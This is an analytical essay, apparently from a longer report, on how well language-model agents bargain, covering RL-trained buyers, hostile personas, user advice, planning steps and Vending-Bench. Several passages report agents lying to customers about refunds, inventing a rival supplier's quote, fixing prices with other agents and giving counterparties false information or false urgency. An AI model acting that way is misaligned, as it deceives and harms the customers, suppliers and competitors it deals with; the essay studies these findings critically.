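One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of \$70. The buyer's budget was \$56, and the seller's cost was \$23.24. Before training, the buyer offered \$50, then its full \$56, and earned a reward of 0. After training, it offered \$10, then \$25, then \$30, which it called its best offer. It bought the cologne at that price and earned a reward of 0.79.

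During the first 12 of 60 training steps, the buyer learned that lower opening offers led to better prices. It then made them so low that sellers often refused to deal. From about step 20 it opened a little higher and its deal rate recovered. After step 30 it lowered its opening offers again while still reaching a deal in about 90% of negotiations. A model given only a persona prompt gets no such feedback on how aggressively it can bargain.

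These are the results on the test products:

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Bargained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | 0.24 |

GPT-5.4 closed as many deals as the trained buyer but gained only about half as much from each, so its performance was far below the best achievable.

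Some of the trained buyer's lead came from practice against this particular seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer. The trained buyer now closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did (75% compared with 91%). Dividing reward by deal rate suggests that it took about 54% of the surplus in each completed deal, while GPT-5.4 took 20%.

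None of the buyers had a ruthless persona, so it is unknown how much of the gap a persona could have closed. A buyer with such a persona might well open at \$10 or make a false "best offer", but training also taught the buyer when to stop.

### Hostile personas for the seller

The researchers then gave the seller a begging, insulting or unyielding persona, and told the unyielding seller to refuse almost every offer. The ordinary seller had no persona, so comparing it with these sellers also shows how much a side earns by using a ruthless persona. Each deal's surplus counts as 1, so the seller's average share is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's reward.

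| Seller's persona | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 buyer | Seller's share against trained buyer | Seller's share against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 against every persona. Against the unyielding seller, its advantage came largely from closing 40% of the negotiations, while GPT-5.4 closed fewer than 7%.

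Hostile personas raised the seller's earnings against the trained buyer and lowered them against GPT-5.4. This reverses the usual pattern, in which ruthless characters gain most from soft opponents. Without a persona, the seller gave the trained buyer 84% of the surplus in each deal, so it lost little when a deal failed, and being stubborn got it a better price in the deals that still closed. Against GPT-5.4 it already kept more than half the surplus, so each failed deal cost it a lot.

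The published figures for GPT-5.4 are inconsistent. The table above uses the detailed results, but the summary in the main text gives lower rewards of 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. With those rewards, the seller's shares would be about 0.51 and 0.07, still no better than the 0.52 it gets without a persona.

### Advice from a user

An agent can also improve without training. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, had eight models play seven negotiation games, including price haggling, a split of \$100 and two games about dividing several kinds of goods. The same model played both sides of each game. In some runs, one agent could consult its user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, before and during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. In the baseline runs, neither agent had a user.

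Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average in this October 2026 study. The percentages are relative to the highest average payout in each game, not exactly to an agent's own baseline. The gain was 35.8% in one of the price-haggling games and 25.9% in the game of splitting \$100. It was close to zero in the two games with several goods, where finding good trades matters as well as holding firm.

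Agents gained nothing (−0.3%) from a user who answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". They gained 7.0% from a user who gave real advice at the start and then became passive. The agents therefore needed the advice, because just having someone to report to didn't help.

The gain from the advice didn't come from revealing what the user wanted, since agents in the baseline runs already had the user's private values in their prompts. In a further test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues also gave those values directly to the agents that had a user, and the gain stayed about the same (24.2% with the values, 24.0% without).

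A user can also give its agent a bargaining plan that includes no persona, as in a sample game over camping supplies. The user told its agent to put firewood first and food second, and to give up water before either. It suggested opening with a request for all the firewood and two of the three packages of food, and told the agent to keep the exact values private. When the other side made a counteroffer, the user approved it as good enough.

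GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% as an agent even though its adviser was a copy of itself. Both copies presumably had the same knowledge of bargaining, but the agent didn't use it as well without advice.

With a user, agents usually made smaller concessions, and they made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of runs instead of 2.9%. But this tactic had almost no correlation with payout (0.08), whereas a more ambitious opening offer had a moderate one (0.39).

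The share of agents that gave the other side false information, invented urgency or offered terms outside the game also rose, from 2.6% to 5.5%. With a passive user, it still rose to 3.7%, although earnings didn't rise. Across all the runs, such misconduct had essentially no correlation with payout.

### Planning before each round

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used exercises from business-school negotiation courses to test a more mechanical kind of help. They added two steps to each model's turn, in which it tracked what the other side seemed to want and then set goals and tactics for the round. NegoMate, which won the MIT competition, had used a similar private analysis.

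In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with several terms, 20 times with the planning steps and 20 times without. The table shows the six models that gained significantly, with GPT-5 for comparison. Value is the total for both sides as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column counts negotiations without a verified deal as zero.

| Model | Value per deal | Verified deals out of 20 | Value per negotiation |
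|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% to 90.3% | 19 to 20 | 76% to 90% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 84.2% to 93.4% | 18 to 18 | 76% to 84% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81.4% to 89.1% | 16 to 16 | 65% to 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% to 89.5% | 18 to 16 | 72% to 72% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% to 96.2% | 19 to 15 | 81% to 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% to 86.0% | 20 to 12 | 75% to 52% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% to 97.0% | 19 to 19 | 91% to 92% |

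Zhu and colleagues conclude that planning helps weaker models catch up and adds little for the strongest. The results for value per deal fit this conclusion. GPT-5 had only 4 points left to gain, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 20 and gained half of them.

Counting the missing deals changes the result for three of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals with planning but completed so many fewer that the pair ended up with less value overall. Some of its missing deals may be formatting errors rather than refusals, because a deal counted only if both models recorded it correctly. With 20 negotiations per condition, the deal counts are also fairly noisy. The exercise shows that most of these models could negotiate better, but it doesn't show how much a single user would gain, because it measures joint value rather than one side's profit.

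### Does a stronger model bargain better?

Opus got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal. In PieArena, students at the end of an MBA negotiation course haggled with GPT-5 over the price of a small property, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. It took significantly more than half even without the planning steps, so a persona would have had less to add here than for most models.

In a job negotiation with several terms, GPT-5 with the planning steps took a 46.2% share against students who had just been coached on this type of negotiation. With 40 sessions, the difference from an even split wasn't significant.

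A model that is good at one kind of bargaining may not be good at another. When 13 models negotiated with one another without planning steps, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in the exercises with several terms but eleventh in price haggling. GPT-5 ranked fourth in the exercises with several terms and first in price haggling.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reached a similar conclusion using the haggling game in which the seller's cost is 40 ZUP and the buyer's limit is 60. Six models each played 120 games as the seller and 120 as the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. A user who picks a model by its benchmark scores could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

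The seller's cost also varied between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. Sellers often opened at 50 or another round number, whatever their cost. A seller who asks for 50 when the buyer would pay 80 gives up as much as 30 in possible profit, and a persona that asked for more might recover some of it.

The final price followed the opening price closely, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring, a bias toward the first number mentioned. The correlation probably overstates the bias, because they measured both prices relative to the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 45, both measures would still rise and fall together as the costs and limits changed. The results do show that strong general reasoning hasn't led these models to calculate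 their opening prices carefully.

### A goal without a character

Telling the model to make as much money as possible is perhaps the simplest alternative to a ruthless persona, but it isn't enough by itself. The untrained Qwen3-30B buyer was told to get the price "as low as possible" and to spend as little as possible, yet it offered its whole budget for the cologne and averaged a reward of 0.01. GPT-5.4 had the same instructions and earned 0.40, so how much a goal helps depends on how well the model can work out how to reach it.

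A character can change how a model plays even when all the players have the same goal, as it did in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma. Directly comparing the effects of a goal and a character would need four groups: one with a neutral prompt, one with a goal, one with a ruthless character, and one with both. None of the studies in this section made that comparison.

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, shows what models do when given a very strong profit goal. Each model starts with \$500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its instructions include "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". This sets a goal, but a model could also read "whatever it takes" as permission to lie.

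Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about \$8,017 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with about \$5,478, according to Inc. Claude also lied to customers about refunds. Its price-fixing took place in the Arena, a competitive version where several models run machines at the same location, Futurism reports. Some of this conduct can't have mattered much to its balance, since one of the refunds was for \$3.50, but fixing prices or inventing a rival supplier could be worth far more.

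Later models don't show a steady link between bad conduct and high earnings. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive practices, apart from some price-fixing, and that it earned less. The drop in earnings may have causes other than better conduct. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost useful details. An Andon Labs co-founder, in a post reproduced on Backlist, adds that Opus 4.8 was weak at resisting adversarial agents. Suppliers can cheat such a model more easily, which lowers its earnings regardless of its own honesty.

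Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to the older tactics but earned less than Opus 4.7. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the Arena, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

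TechRepublic links Claude Opus 5's record balance to broken agreements between rival agents, but TechFeed says Opus 5 set the record in the solo test, which has no rival agents. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about \$7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about \$7,400.

These comparisons are all between models that differ in planning, memory and much else besides honesty. To show that harsher conduct caused higher earnings, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without a rule against lying and collusion.

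PieArena roughly estimates that, in completed deals with several terms, a model that always lied would take about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus than one that never lied. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of its negotiations and Grok-4 in about 11%, so by that estimate Gemini's extra lying would gain it less than 1 percentage point. Even that gain may not come from the lies, since the models that lied more may also have bargained harder.
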